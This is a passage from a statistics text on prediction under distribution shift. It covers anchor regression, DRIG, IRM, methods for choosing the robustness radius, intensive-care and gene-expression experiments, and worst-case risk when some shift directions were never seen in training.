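The term $C(w)$ is the effect of a change in the distribution of the stable features. The shift Δ in the unstable features is bounded by ρ through the condition $\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top]\preceq\rho^2P_\mathcal{U}$, which uses the same matrix order as anchor regression and DRIG. The last term follows because the shift changes the score by $w^\top\Delta$, and the logistic loss never changes by more than the score does.

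The increase in error is therefore at most the size of the shift times the predictor's sensitivity to it. In the small hospital model, the corresponding term was $(1-b)^2t^2$, the product of their squares. If the shift can be any size, only a predictor with zero sensitivity is safe, which is full invariance. If ρ is bounded, some sensitivity is acceptable. In practice some always remains, because the estimated directions are not exact. For a fixed number of features, the part of the bound due to this estimation error decreases like one over the square root of the number of pairs and grows with the noise in the pairs.

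Bai and colleagues compared eight training objectives with and without GRIT on a version of Colored MNIST and on Waterbirds, which contains pictures of land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. GRIT raised the average accuracy in all 16 cases:

| Objective | Colored MNIST, test | with GRIT | Waterbirds, worst group | with GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.0% | 67.9% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
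| IRMv1 | 59.9% | 70.3% | 47.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 30.9% | 68.0% | 79.8% | 81.9% |

On Waterbirds, IRMv1 alone did worse than ERM. The comparison favours GRIT in one respect, since GRIT is given 240 or 256 pairs that differ only in the misleading cue, which shows what should be ignored. The pairs have to cover every misleading cue. In a third dataset, both the background and a nearby object were correlated with the type of car. Worst-group accuracy was 57% with pairs that varied only the background, 44% with pairs that varied only the object, and 72% with an equal mix of the same total size.

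### Checks before relying on IRM

The first step is to list the features whose relation to Y might change in new environments and compare their number with the number of training environments that differ in distinct ways. With six hospitals and 150 covariates, the linear results apply only if there is good reason to think that at most five features are unstable. That reason can't come from the data alone, because with too few environments an unstable combination of features can look exactly like a stable one.

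The fitted model needs a check as well, since a small IRMv1 penalty does not establish invariance. One check is to group the predictions into bins and compare the average outcome in each bin between environments. In the two-bit example, the predictor that IRMv1 selects gives 0.29 when the shape bit is 1 and the colour disagrees. The average outcome in those cases is 0.38 in the first training environment and 0.50 in the second. By symmetry, the opposite cases can be pooled with these, and about 4,000 examples per environment are enough to detect the difference. Where the invariant predictor gives 0.8, the average outcome is 0.8 in both environments. This check can't detect the constructions of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which pass every test inside the training environments.

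The error on a held-out environment gives evidence about the error on new ones. One held-out environment is used to choose λ and the stopping point, and another to measure the final error. IRM needs at least two environments for training, so this takes at least four in total. The held-out environment has to differ from the training ones as much as the new environment the model is meant to withstand. In Colored MNIST, a held-out environment like those in training would favour a model that uses colour, which has an accuracy of 80% or 90% there, over the invariant model with 75%. Selection would then pick a model like the one ERM gives.

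If no such environment exists, the user can make one by resampling. Tan and colleagues vary the ratio of positive labels between two sources in the test data and plot worst-group accuracy against the logarithm of this ratio. On their three main datasets the relation was nearly linear, with $R^2$ between 0.86 and 0.97, while accuracy on data like the training data was a poor guide to accuracy under these shifts. A steep line means the model still depends on the source.

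ERM should get the same number of hyperparameter settings, the same selection rule and the same random seeds as IRM. The comparison should also include ERM trained on data resampled so that label frequencies are the same in every environment. If IRM's advantage over both versions of ERM is smaller than the variation between seeds, the simpler method is the better choice.

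## Choosing the strength of protection

A user can tune the radius γ of anchor regression or DRIG on a held-out environment, as with λ in IRM. But γ also measures the size of a shift, so a user who knows something about the next environment can often set it without tuning.

### A known or expected shift

With one shifted variable, the anchor regression radius is the squared size of the expected shift divided by the average squared shift in training. With several covariates, let $d$ be the difference between the new hospital's mean covariates and the training mean, and let $\Sigma_B$ be the covariance matrix of the hospital means. The smallest radius that covers the shift is

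$$\gamma = d^\top\Sigma_B^{-1}d,$$

provided that the outcome moves with the covariates as it did in training. If there are too few hospitals to invert $\Sigma_B$, the formula still works on the combinations of covariates in which the training hospitals differed.

In DRIG, the choice of $\gamma$ also depends on the weight $\omega_0$ of the reference environment, because the average in the objective includes that environment's zero shift. Protecting against shifts with $k$ times the average second moment of the shifts in the other environments requires $\gamma = k/(1-\omega_0)$. In the two-environment example of Shen and colleagues, both weights are one half, so the best $\gamma$ is $2k$.

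If there are no data from the new environment, Shen and colleagues leave the choice of γ to domain expertise, which is also how DRO users usually have to choose the size of the ball.

### A quantile of the error

Rothenhäusler and colleagues also give γ a meaning that requires no causal model. Suppose X, Y and the anchor A are jointly normal. At a given anchor value, the expected squared error of a predictor is the variance that A does not explain plus the square of the mean residual at that value. Across anchor values, the mean residual has a normal distribution with variance $\mathbb{E}[(P_AR_b)^2]$, so its square is this variance times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. The α-quantile of the error across anchor values therefore equals the anchor regression objective with

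$$\gamma = \text{the α-quantile of } \chi^2_1.$$

For the 95% quantile this gives $\gamma = 1.96^2 \approx 3.84$. If prescribing levels in the small model were normal with variance 1, anchor regression with this $\gamma$ would have a coefficient of 1.34 and an error of at most 4.32 at 95% of hospitals. The bound for OLS would be 4.93.

The chi-squared variable has one degree of freedom however many anchors there are, because the residual is a single number. Covering 95% of the shifts themselves takes a larger radius. For five independent anchors the radius is 11.1, the 95% quantile of a chi-squared variable with five degrees of freedom. With five anchors and $\gamma=3.84$, more than half of the shifts lie outside the robustness set, even though the predictor's error stays below the bound at 95% of hospitals.

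Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against using this rule in practice because the link between γ and the quantiles is more complicated when the data are not normal. In their bike rental data, the best γ for the 90% quantile of the daily error was about 2, while the rule gives 2.7. For the 5% quantile it was about 0.35, while the rule gives 0.004.

### Held-out environments

They recommend cross-validation instead:

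1. Choose a quantile of the error, such as 90%.
2. Divide the environments into folds, keeping all data from an environment in the same fold.
3. For each fold, fit anchor regression on the other folds at each γ. Compute the average squared error in every held-out environment, and take the chosen quantile of these averages.
4. Average the quantiles over the folds and pick the γ with the lowest result.

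Splitting rows at random would put every environment on both sides of the split, so the held-out data would contain no new shift and validation would favour a γ near 1. In the bike data, the folds were five consecutive blocks of time. The best γ lowered the 90% quantile by about 10% relative to OLS. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the same held-out days were used to choose γ and measure the gain.

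A 90% quantile means little with only six hospitals. The usual alternative is leave-one-environment-out validation, which holds out one hospital at a time and averages the errors, but this average mostly reflects typical shifts. Suppose $k$ equally large environments differ only in their means. The average squared distance between a held-out mean and the mean of the others is then $k/(k-2)$ times the average spread among the others. Since the average error depends only on the mean squared shift, validation selects a γ of roughly $k/(k-2)$, or 1.5 for six hospitals. This γ is too small for a seventh hospital unless it resembles the first six.

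### Four prediction tasks in intensive care

Londschien and colleagues tried leave-one-environment-out validation on the nine intensive-care databases, which hold about 10 million observations. They predicted four outcomes:

- circulatory failure within 8 hours, defined as low blood pressure (or treatment to raise it) together with high blood lactate
- severe acute kidney injury within 48 hours
- the logarithm of lactate 4 hours ahead
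- the logarithm of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead

The six core databases come from Amsterdam, Salzburg, a Swiss hospital, a network of 207 American hospitals, and two periods at one Boston hospital. To test on a core database, Londschien and colleagues trained on the other five. They trained on all six to test on the three databases they expected to be most dissimilar. These are the children's hospital and the database of patients with suspected infection, both in China, and a group of 12 hospitals around Chicago with sparser records. The researchers reserved 15% of the patients in every database for testing.

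The table shows the improvements that a γ above 1 could bring. The first two rows are for mean squared error, and the last is for the area under the precision-recall curve, a common measure of accuracy for rare events.

| Outcome and model | Sites with smaller gains | Sites with larger gains |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, anchor boosting | American network, Swiss hospital, older Boston records and Chicago, about 1% | children's hospital, about 3% |
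| Creatinine, linear | American network and older Boston records, under 1% | Salzburg, infection patients and children's hospital, 1–3% |
| Kidney injury, anchor boosting | some sites, about 1% | children's hospital, about 4% |

For lactate and circulatory failure, a γ above 1 tended to help at some sites, often the three dissimilar ones. Sites missing from a row showed no clear benefit.

Londschien and colleagues also expressed errors as numbers of patients, because a gain of 1% sounds negligible. They trained models on 25, 35, 50 and more patients from the target site alone, with 20 random draws per size, and found the size at which the median model matched the external one. For creatinine at the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough, which makes that hospital the most dissimilar site by this measure. The best γ roughly doubled the number of local patients needed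 to match the external model for anchor boosting on the older Boston records, and for linear anchor regression on the American network, Salzburg and the infection patients. A 1% gain can make this much difference because a model's error falls slowly as the number of patients grows.

Londschien and colleagues conclude that the gains are largest at the most dissimilar sites. The children's hospital fits this conclusion in percentage terms, but its gain measured in patients is fairly small.

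### What validation chose

Validation usually chose a γ between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three dissimilar ones. Nothing in the core data indicated that a larger γ was needed, so the gains in the table are upper limits on what a user would have obtained at those three sites.

If γ is chosen to minimise the worst held-out error instead of the average, the noisiest site may determine the choice, although this criterion seems to suit a worst-case method better. One could partly correct for this by subtracting from each site's error the lowest error that any γ achieves there, and then choosing the γ with the smallest maximum difference. For yes-or-no outcomes, Londschien and colleagues validated with the negative log-likelihood, which, unlike the area under the precision-recall curve, is sensitive to badly calibrated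 probabilities.

The best γ also depended on λ, the weight of the linear models' elastic-net penalty. For both creatinine and lactate, the best γ fell about tenfold when λ rose tenfold. Londschien and colleagues know of no explanation for this. Part of the reason may be that shrinking the coefficients already protects against some shifts, as ridge regression does against measurement error, but that doesn't explain why the product of λ and γ should stay roughly constant. A γ calculated from the expected size of the shift can therefore be badly wrong for a penalised model, so it is safer to tune γ and λ together on a grid.

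Anchor boosting showed no such pattern. The curves for 500, 1,000 and 2,000 trees had similar shapes at a fixed tree depth, which suggests that the anchor penalty acts mainly in the early trees.

For the lactate task, Londschien and colleagues also tried four anchors: the database label; the label plus admission type, ward, insurance and year; the diagnosis codes; and the patient's identity. With each, some γ above 1 lowered the error of the linear model at Salzburg, Chicago and the children's hospital. The diagnosis codes therefore helped on this task too, even though they are not exogenous.

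### Matching the new environment with DRIG-A

Data from the new hospital give more direct information about the radius, even without outcomes. For example, Shen and colleagues consider predicting a patient's heart rate 48 hours after admission. The hospital has covariates for every new patient but outcomes only for the few who arrived at least two days ago.

Their method DRIG-A uses the fact that DRIG is least squares on the second-moment matrix

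$$J = G^0+\sum_e\tilde\omega_e\,(G^e-G^0),\qquad \tilde\omega_e=\gamma\,\omega_e.$$

If $J$ equals the second-moment matrix $G^v$ of the new environment, DRIG gives the best linear predictor there. DRIG-A therefore picks the non-negative weights that bring $J$ closest to an estimate $\hat G^v$:

$$\min_{\tilde\omega\ge0}\; n_u\lVert J_{xx}-\hat G^v_{xx}\rVert^2+n_l\Big(2\lVert J_{xy}-\hat G^v_{xy}\rVert^2+(J_{yy}-\hat G^v_{yy})^2\Big).$$

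Here $n_u$ and $n_l$ are the numbers of unlabelled and labelled cases, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The radius is the sum of the chosen weights. The problem is convex. With no labelled cases, only the first term remains. DRIG's worst-case theorem still applies, but its robustness set now depends on the target sample.

In the small model, suppose the reference hospital prescribes at level 0 and the other training hospital at level 1. The second moments of the dose are then 2 and 3, and the expected products of dose and outcome are 4 and 5. If the doses at a new hospital have a second moment of 6, DRIG-A solves $2+\tilde\omega=6$ to get a weight of 4. The resulting coefficient is $(4+4)/6=1.33$, the best one for a hospital that prescribes at level 2.

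The same doses could also come, as in the earlier example, from a hospital that prescribes normally to patients who are sicker by 2 units. DRIG-A would again return 1.33, with an error of 15, whereas the coefficient 2, which gives no protection, has an error of 7. Labelled cases reveal the problem, because the average product of dose and outcome would be 16 at this hospital, while a weight of 4 implies 8. No weight can match both this 16 and the average squared dose of 6. With 30 labelled patients, the standard error of the average product is between 2 and 3, so the mismatch would usually be visible. The remaining difference between $J$ and $\hat G^v$ is therefore worth inspecting before using the fitted radius.

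### A matrix of radii

DRIG-A has only one weight for each environment other than the reference. That is usually too few to match a whole matrix when there are many covariates. DRIG-A+ replaces the radius with a matrix $\Gamma_x$ for the covariates and a number $\gamma_y$ for the outcome. With Γ the block-diagonal matrix made of the two, it fits least squares to

$$G^0+\Gamma\Big[\sum_e\omega_e(G^e-G^0)\Big]\Gamma.$$

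Setting Γ to $\sqrt\gamma$ times the identity gives back DRIG with radius γ. Write $\Delta_x$ and $\Delta_{xy}$ for the covariate block and the covariate–outcome block of the sum in brackets. The coefficients are then

$$b=\big(G^0_{xx}+\Gamma_x\Delta_x\Gamma_x\big)^{-1}\big(G^0_{xy}+\gamma_y\,\Gamma_x\Delta_{xy}\big).$$

Shen and colleagues set the two parameters in turn:

1. Use the unlabelled cases to choose $\Gamma_x$ so that $G^0_{xx}+\Gamma_x\Delta_x\Gamma_x$ equals the covariate matrix of the new environment.
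2. Use the labelled cases to choose the $\gamma_y$ with the lowest error in the new environment.

The first step has an exact solution if the training environments together vary every covariate and the new environment's second moments are at least as large as those of the reference.

DRIG-A+ thus uses the labelled cases to estimate a single number, while least squares on the new data has to estimate one product with the outcome for each covariate. With one covariate, the two methods give the same answer. With many covariates, DRIG-A+ is much less noisy but can be biased. The labels only determine how far to move from $G^0_{xy}$ along the direction $\Gamma_x\Delta_{xy}$, so if the true products do not lie on that line, more labels won't remove the bias.

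Shen and colleagues prove that with more than one covariate, many unlabelled cases and few enough labelled ones, DRIG-A+ has a lower expected error than least squares on the same target data. The proof assumes that the training distributions are known and that the products of covariates and outcome vary enough in the new environment. The size of the advantage remains unclear. DRIG-A+ is more flexible than DRIG, but in general it does not recover the causal coefficients in settings where DRIG would.

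The gene-data experiment tested DRIG-A and DRIG-A+ by pooling the 50 difficult test environments into one target. With relatively few labelled cells, both methods beat DRIG and anchor regression at a fixed $\gamma=10$. DRIG-A+ did better than DRIG-A, and was more accurate and more stable than least squares on the target cells. Its advantage over least squares shrank as the number of labelled cells grew. Because the target is an average over 50 environments, the experiment does not show how well the methods adapt to a single unusual one.

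### Refitting and the three regimes

With more labelled patients, a hospital can adjust the coefficients themselves. For linear models, Londschien and colleagues start from the anchor regression estimate $\hat\beta_{\text{source}}$ and minimise

$$\sum_{i\in\text{target}}(y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2+\alpha\,\lVert\beta-\hat\beta_{\text{source}}\rVert^2.$$

With a single covariate of mean square 1, the result is a weighted average of the two estimates, with weight $n/(n+\alpha)$ on the one from the $n$ target patients. Refitting anchor boosting keeps the splits of every tree and recomputes the leaf values on the target patients with $\gamma=1$. Each new leaf value is a mixture of the old value and the recomputed one, and leaves without target patients keep the old value. Leaf values take fewer patients to estimate than split points. Five-fold cross-validation on the target patients chooses $\gamma$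 together with $\alpha$ or the mixing weight.

Comparing the refitted model with the external model and with one trained only on target patients, Londschien and colleagues found three regimes:

| Labelled target patients | Best model | How to choose γ |
|---|---|---|
| Very few | external model, unchanged | on other hospitals |
| More | external model, refitted | by cross-validation on the target patients |
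| Many | model trained on the target alone | no γ needed |

The boundaries varied widely with the site and the outcome. For the core databases other than Salzburg, the external data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. For lactate and creatinine at the children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients. Some of the upper boundaries are best read as orders of magnitude, because they come from extrapolated curves where the database contains fewer patients than the boundary.

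Collecting more external data is an alternative to choosing a better γ. Londschien and colleagues cite earlier work by Burger and others on a large foundation model for intensive care, where quadrupling the external data helped about as much as doubling the local data.

### How many labels a choice requires

Cross-validation on target patients involves choosing between predictors with similar errors. A result from Kostin and colleagues applies to this choice. Beyond a minimum that depends on the number of covariates, the number of labelled cases needed grows like 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between two candidates' errors in the new population. Their candidates are linear regressions on different subsets of the covariates, all fitted to source data. The result assumes that source data are abundant and that the best candidate's error is small relative to the gap or to the sampling error.

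The table gives this gap for two candidates in their skin cancer example, the regression on all four covariates and the regression on the best invariant set:

| Squared shift $t^2$ | All covariates | Best invariant set | Gap Δ | 1/Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | no limit |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 12 | 1.67 | 0.50 | 1.17 | 0.9 |

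The last column shows how the number of labels needed scales, not the actual sample size to use. Choosing correctly takes the most labels around $t^2=1.5$, where the two errors cross and a wrong choice adds almost no error.

Kostin and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that, with fewer than a constant times 1/Δ labelled cases, any rule that selects one of the two candidates will, in some problems, select the worse one with at least a fixed probability. Methods that combine the candidates or fit something new do little better, since each has an excess error of at least Δ/8 in some problem.

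Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled cases may take on the order of 1/Δ² cases, or about 324 instead of 18 in the second row. The procedure of Kostin and colleagues reaches the faster rate as follows:

1. Fit every candidate on the source data, and split the labelled target cases into two halves.
2. Fit least squares on all covariates to the first half. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ from this fit by more than its estimation error allows. If no candidate is left, return the least-squares fit.
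3. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average, and discard those whose predictions are too far from it.
4. Repeat step 3 until it discards nothing, and return the average. If it would discard every candidate, return the closest one.

Step 2 ensures that the result is never much worse than it would be without the source data. The theory does not determine the constants in the thresholds, so the procedure is more a guide to what is possible than a finished tool.

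The same example shows why it helps to keep several candidates. If two source environments differ only in the first cause, invariant causal prediction returns that cause alone, with an error of $2+t^2$ in the new population, while IRM, V-REx and group DRO all return the regression on all covariates. Eight subsets contain the first cause and pass the invariance test, including the best invariant set. But for $t^2$ between about 0.9 and 2.5, the regression on the first cause and both symptoms has the lowest error of the eight, $0.4+0.04\,t^2$, even though it is not invariant.

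The theorems concern subsets of covariates, not a grid of radii, but the statistical problem is similar, and they help explain the three regimes. In the intensive-care study, a better γ often reduced the error by about 1%. If the gap Δ is 1% of the noise variance, and that variance is taken as the unit, 1/Δ is 100 before any constant factor. One patient's hourly observations are strongly correlated, so a hospital with 25 or 50 labelled patients can hardly tell such values of γ apart and has to choose γ using other hospitals' data.

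The third regime starts only at a large sample size because a model trained from scratch has to estimate every coefficient. With 150 covariates, ordinary linear regression needs about 5,000 independent cases before its estimation error falls to 3% of the noise variance. With fewer cases, an external model whose error is within 3% of the best possible is the better choice, even if its γ is not quite right.

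## Checking for shifts that training never showed

Increasing γ in anchor regression or DRIG protects against larger shifts only in the directions in which the training environments differed. Under shifts in other directions, the fitted predictor can fail at any γ, and the training data do not show how badly.

### Two drugs, one of them always prescribed alike

Suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the doses of two drugs, and that the training hospitals prescribe the first drug differently but the second alike:

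$$X_1=A+\eta_1,\qquad X_2=\eta_2,\qquad Y=X_1+X_2+\xi.$$

Both causal coefficients are 1. The three noise terms have variance 1, and $A$ has a mean square of 1. The noise in the two doses is uncorrelated, but a hidden illness gives each dose a covariance of 0.5 with ξ. The anchor regression coefficients are

$$b_1=1+\frac{0.5}{1+\gamma},\qquad b_2=1.5.$$

The first coefficient is 1.25 for OLS and 1.08 at $\gamma=5$, and it tends to the causal value of 1 as $\gamma$ grows. The second stays at 1.5 for every $\gamma$, because the penalty depends only on differences between hospitals and the hospitals do not differ in $X_2$. If a new hospital prescribes the second drug at $s$ above the usual level, the error rises by $(1.5-1)^2s^2=0.25\,s^2$.

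The figure of 0.25 assumes that the causal coefficient of $X_2$ is 1, which can't be established from the training data. The same data could arise if the second drug raises Y by 1.5 per unit and its dose is unrelated to the illness, or if the drug has no effect and its dose has a covariance of 1.5 with the unexplained part of Y. A shift in $X_2$ adds nothing to the error in the first case and $2.25\,s^2$ in the second. For a causal coefficient $c$ the added error is $(1.5-c)^2s^2$, and every value of $c$ fits the training data. The true worst-case risk over shifts in both drugs therefore cannot be computed, even from unlimited training data.

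Causal regularisation has the same gap. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* notes that its limiting equation has a unique solution only if the two environments differ in all covariate directions. When interventions affect only a few covariates, the equation has either infinitely many solutions or none. In this example, any coefficient on $X_2$ solves the equation, and as γ grows, the estimate again approaches 1.5, the coefficient with the lowest training error.

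Correlated covariates can make a larger γ harmful. If the noise in the two doses has a correlation of 0.5 and nothing else changes, the coefficient on $X_2$ rises from 1.43 for OLS to 1.48 at $\gamma=5$ and towards 1.5 in the limit. As γ grows, anchor regression relies less on the first dose as a sign of illness and more on the second. A shift in $X_2$ then adds $0.18\,s^2$ to the error of OLS and $0.25\,s^2$ to the error at infinite γ.

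Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG protects against shifts in strictly more directions than anchor regression if the training shifts vary at all within environments. Suppose again that the noise is uncorrelated, and that some hospitals vary the second dose more between patients, which raises its average variance by 0.5. DRIG at $\gamma=5$ then has a coefficient of 1.14 on $X_2$, while anchor regression has 1.33 at every $\gamma$. But DRIG does not protect against shifts in a covariate if no training environment shifted its mean or variance.

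### The worst case over all causal models that fit

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask how well any method can do in this situation. They assume that environments shift only the covariates, not Y or the hidden confounders, and that one training environment is an unshifted reference. The change in $\mathbb{E}[XY]$ between the reference and another environment then equals the change in $\mathbb{E}[XX^\top]$ times the causal coefficients. Training therefore determines the causal coefficients along the seen directions, those spanned by the average change in $\mathbb{E}[XX^\top]$, but gives no information about them along the orthogonal, unseen directions.

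The risk is then partially identified, meaning that the data narrow it to a set of values but not to one. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang take the largest value in that set, which they call the worst-case robust risk. Let the test shifts have second moments of at most $\gamma M+\gamma' UU^\top$, where $M$ describes shifts in seen directions and the columns of $U$ are orthogonal unit vectors in unseen directions. For a predictor $b$ the worst-case robust risk is

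$$R_0(b)+\gamma\,(b^S-b)^\top M\,(b^S-b)+\gamma'\big(c_{\max}+\lVert U^\top b\rVert\big)^2.$$

$R_0(b)$ is the error in the reference environment, and $b^S$ is the part of the causal coefficients that training determines. $c_{\max}$ is the largest length that the undetermined part can have. To calculate it, the user has to assume that the whole vector of causal coefficients is no longer than some $C$, which gives $c_{\max}^2=C^2-\lVert b^S\rVert^2$.

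The first two terms are the earlier bounded-shift objective. For the third, let α be the undetermined part of the causal coefficients. A shift in the unseen directions adds at most $\gamma'\lVert U^\top\alpha-U^\top b\rVert^2$ to the error, and this bound is largest when α has length $c_{\max}$ and points the opposite way from the predictor. Without a bound $C$, the worst case is infinite.

Expanding the square in the third term gives a ridge penalty on $U^\top b$ and a penalty proportional to its length. A penalty on the length can make $U^\top b$ exactly zero, as the lasso does with single coefficients. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang prove that the best predictor ignores the unseen directions completely once

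$$\gamma'\ \ge\ \frac{(1+\kappa)\,\lVert U^\top q\rVert}{c_{\max}},\qquad q=\mathbb{E}_0\big[X(Y-X^\top b^S)\big],$$

where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the covariates' covariance matrix in the reference environment. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with two drugs, let the user assume that the causal coefficient of $X_2$ lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The formula then gives a threshold of 2, but a direct calculation shows that the best coefficient is

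$$b_2=1.5\,\frac{1-\gamma'}{1+\gamma'}$$

up to $\gamma'=1$ and zero from there on. A shift of one standard deviation in the second dose is thus enough to make the cautious predictor drop it.

The table gives the worst-case robust risk when shifts in the first dose have a mean square of up to 5.

| Squared unseen shift γ′ | OLS | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Best predictor | Its coefficient on $X_2$ |
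|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 3.13 | 2.96 | 2.51 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.38 | 5.21 | 3.71 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 9.88 | 9.71 | 5.21 | 0 |
| 4 | 36.88 | 36.71 | 11.96 | 0 |

The risk of OLS and of anchor regression rises by 9 per unit of $\gamma'$, while the risk of the best predictor rises by 2.25 per unit beyond $\gamma'=1$. No method can avoid the increase of 2.25, because an unknown causal effect moves Y whether or not the predictor uses the covariate. Anchor regression is the best choice only for tiny unseen shifts. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang conclude that when all shifts are new, its risk grows at the same rate as that of OLS, so it offers no advantage. In the example the rates are equal at every γ. They can differ when the noise in the seen and unseen directions is correlated, and the earlier calculation with correlated doses shows that the risk of OLS can then grow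 more slowly.

The best predictor in the table is best only against the least favourable causal model. The actual causal coefficient of $X_2$, the second dose, is 1, and dropping $X_2$ then increases the error by $2.25+0.75\,s^2$ compared with keeping it at a coefficient of 1.5. Dropping it lowers the error only if the causal coefficient is below 0.75 and the shift is large enough. If the causal coefficient is 0, the shift has to exceed one standard deviation. So a user who can rule out a weak effect on pharmacological grounds should keep the covariate, and the choice of $c_{\max}$ deserves at least as much thought as the choice of γ. The bound is also symmetric around zero, although the sign of a drug's effect is usually known.

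A small new dataset can settle the matter. If one hospital gives the second drug at a level one unit higher than the reference and is otherwise like it, OLS fitted to the reference data has a mean residual of $c-1.5$ at that hospital. With 50 patients the standard error of this mean is 0.1, which is small enough to tell a coefficient of 0 from one of 1 or 1.5. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang suggest using the least favourable causal model to decide which intervention to observe next.

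### Fitting the cautious predictor, and 28 genes

The estimate takes five steps:

1. Estimate the seen directions from the differences between the environments' second-moment matrices and that of the reference. Sampling noise gives these differences full rank, so small eigenvalues have to be cut off.
2. Split the expected test shifts into a seen and an unseen part.
3. Estimate $b^S$ by projecting the anchor regression or DRIG solution for very large γ onto the seen directions.
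4. Choose $C$ and compute $c_{\max}$.
5. Minimise the worst-case robust risk, which is a convex function of $b$. The reference error has to be an average over patients, not a sum, or γ and γ′ no longer measure shift sizes.

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang first simulated 15 covariates and six mean shifts, with causal coefficients chosen to be as unfavourable as the training data allowed. When the shifts were only in seen directions, the risk of anchor regression and the cautious predictor stayed flat as the shifts grew, while the risk of OLS rose linearly. When shifts in two unseen directions were added, the risk of all three rose, but much more steeply for OLS and anchor regression. The results confirm the formulas, but they can't show how often such unfavourable cases occur, because the coefficients were chosen to produce one.

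Real data are a better test of that. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang used data from experiments that suppressed one gene at a time in K562 cells, a line of human leukaemia cells. They took the 28 genes that were always active in unperturbed cells and predicted each from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Each training set contained 10,691 unperturbed cells and only 20 cells in which one of the three predictor genes was suppressed. In the test sets, 0, 33, 67 or 100% of the cells came from suppression of the other two predictor genes, which was absent from training, and the rest came from the same kind of perturbation as in training. They also varied the strength of the shift by selecting perturbed cells, from the 10% closest to the unperturbed average up to the closest 90%.

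Anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors when the test data contained no unseen perturbations. Once it contained some, both did worse than OLS, and their gap to the cautious predictor widened as the share of unseen perturbations grew. The errors of the earlier methods, including invariant causal prediction, rose considerably with the strength of the shift, while the error of the cautious predictor stayed fairly stable.

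The ranking is plausible, but the comparison is not quite even. All the methods with a radius used $\gamma=50$, without tuning. If anchor regression and DRIG weighted the environments by their number of cells, as the theory does, the 20 perturbed cells had a weight of about 0.2%. A $\gamma$ of 50 then covers mean shifts only up to 0.3 times the size of the one in training. The cautious predictor used the identity matrix as its bound on the shifts, so the same $\gamma$ gave it a different amount of protection. The results are also averages over 84 combinations of gene and training set, so they do not show how often caution made predictions worse.

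### Comparing the covariates of the new environment

A user who has covariates from the new environment, but no outcomes, can check whether its shift lies in the seen directions:

1. Subtract the reference environment's means from the covariates in every environment, including the new one.
2. Compute $D$, the average excess of the training environments' second-moment matrices over that of the reference. For anchor regression, use only the mean shifts. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are clearly larger than those from comparing two random halves of the reference data. They span the seen directions.
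3. Compute the same excess, $T$, for the new environment.
4. Within the seen directions, find the smallest γ for which $T\preceq\gamma D$. This is the radius that the new environment requires.
5. Project $T$ onto the unseen directions to get $T_u$, and compute $b^\top T_u\,b$ for the fitted predictor.

The number in step 5 is the error that the unseen shift adds if the causal coefficients in those directions are zero. At a hospital that gives the second drug at a level 2 units higher, it is $1.5^2\cdot4=9$. The causal coefficient is actually 1, so the error increases by $(1.5-1)^2\cdot4=1$. The largest increase for any causal coefficient between −1.5 and 1.5 is 36. The leading eigenvector of $T_u$ shows which covariates have moved, and this helps a clinician judge how plausible each of these numbers is.

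Kostin, Gnecco and Yang propose bounding the shift by the full second-moment matrix of the new covariates. This bound is valid but loose, because the matrix also includes the ordinary variation between patients, which is present in every direction. Subtracting the reference matrix leaves only the shift.

With many covariates, almost any new environment has some shift in unseen directions. If there are 150 covariates and six hospitals that differ only in their means, only about 3% of the squared size of a random shift would lie in the seen directions. Real shifts are probably less random than that, so the check needs a baseline, which can be found by leaving out each training hospital in turn and computing its unseen share from the other five. A new hospital is a concern if its unseen share, or its value in step 5, is clearly above those of the left-out hospitals. The new hospital's sample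 must also be large enough, since 100 patients with 150 standardised covariates have an apparent squared mean shift of about 1.5 from sampling noise alone.

The check also shows where outcome labels would help most. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) studies shifts that come from a hidden confounder and stay within a few directions. The difference between the source and target covariance matrices then has low rank, so unlabelled covariates are enough to find those directions. A hospital can use its few labelled patients to refit the predictor along those directions only. In the example with two drugs, that means re-estimating one coefficient instead of two.

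A predictor can pass this check and still be unsafe. Like DRIG-A without labels, the check cannot distinguish a hospital that prescribes more from one whose patients are sicker, and it does not detect shifts in Y itself. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang rule out both problems by assumption. A user needs outcomes from the new environment, or knowledge of how it differs, to rule them out.

### Synthetic environments from a single dataset

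IRM doesn't help when there are no environment labels or the environments barely differ, because its guarantee requires many diverse environments. Yang and colleagues instead use a property of a causal predictor that can be seen within one dataset. They assume that $Y=g_0(X)+\varepsilon$, where $g_0$ is the causal function and the noise ε is independent of $g_0(X)$. The mean squared error of $g_0$ is then the same for patients with low predictions and patients with high ones.

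To turn this into a comparison of environments, they reweight the patients according to the prediction, for example by keeping only those with predictions below some threshold. This changes the distribution of the covariates but leaves the distribution of Y given X as it was. A predictor has equal error in all such synthetic environments exactly when its mean squared error does not depend on the predicted value, and checking the populations below each threshold is enough. For a predictor $g$ with squared errors $r_i$, the penalty $\mathcal{T}(g)$ takes four steps:

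1. Sort the $n$ patients by their predictions.
2. Subtract the mean squared error from each $r_i$.
3. Form the running total of these differences and divide it by $n$.
4. Average the squares of the running totals.

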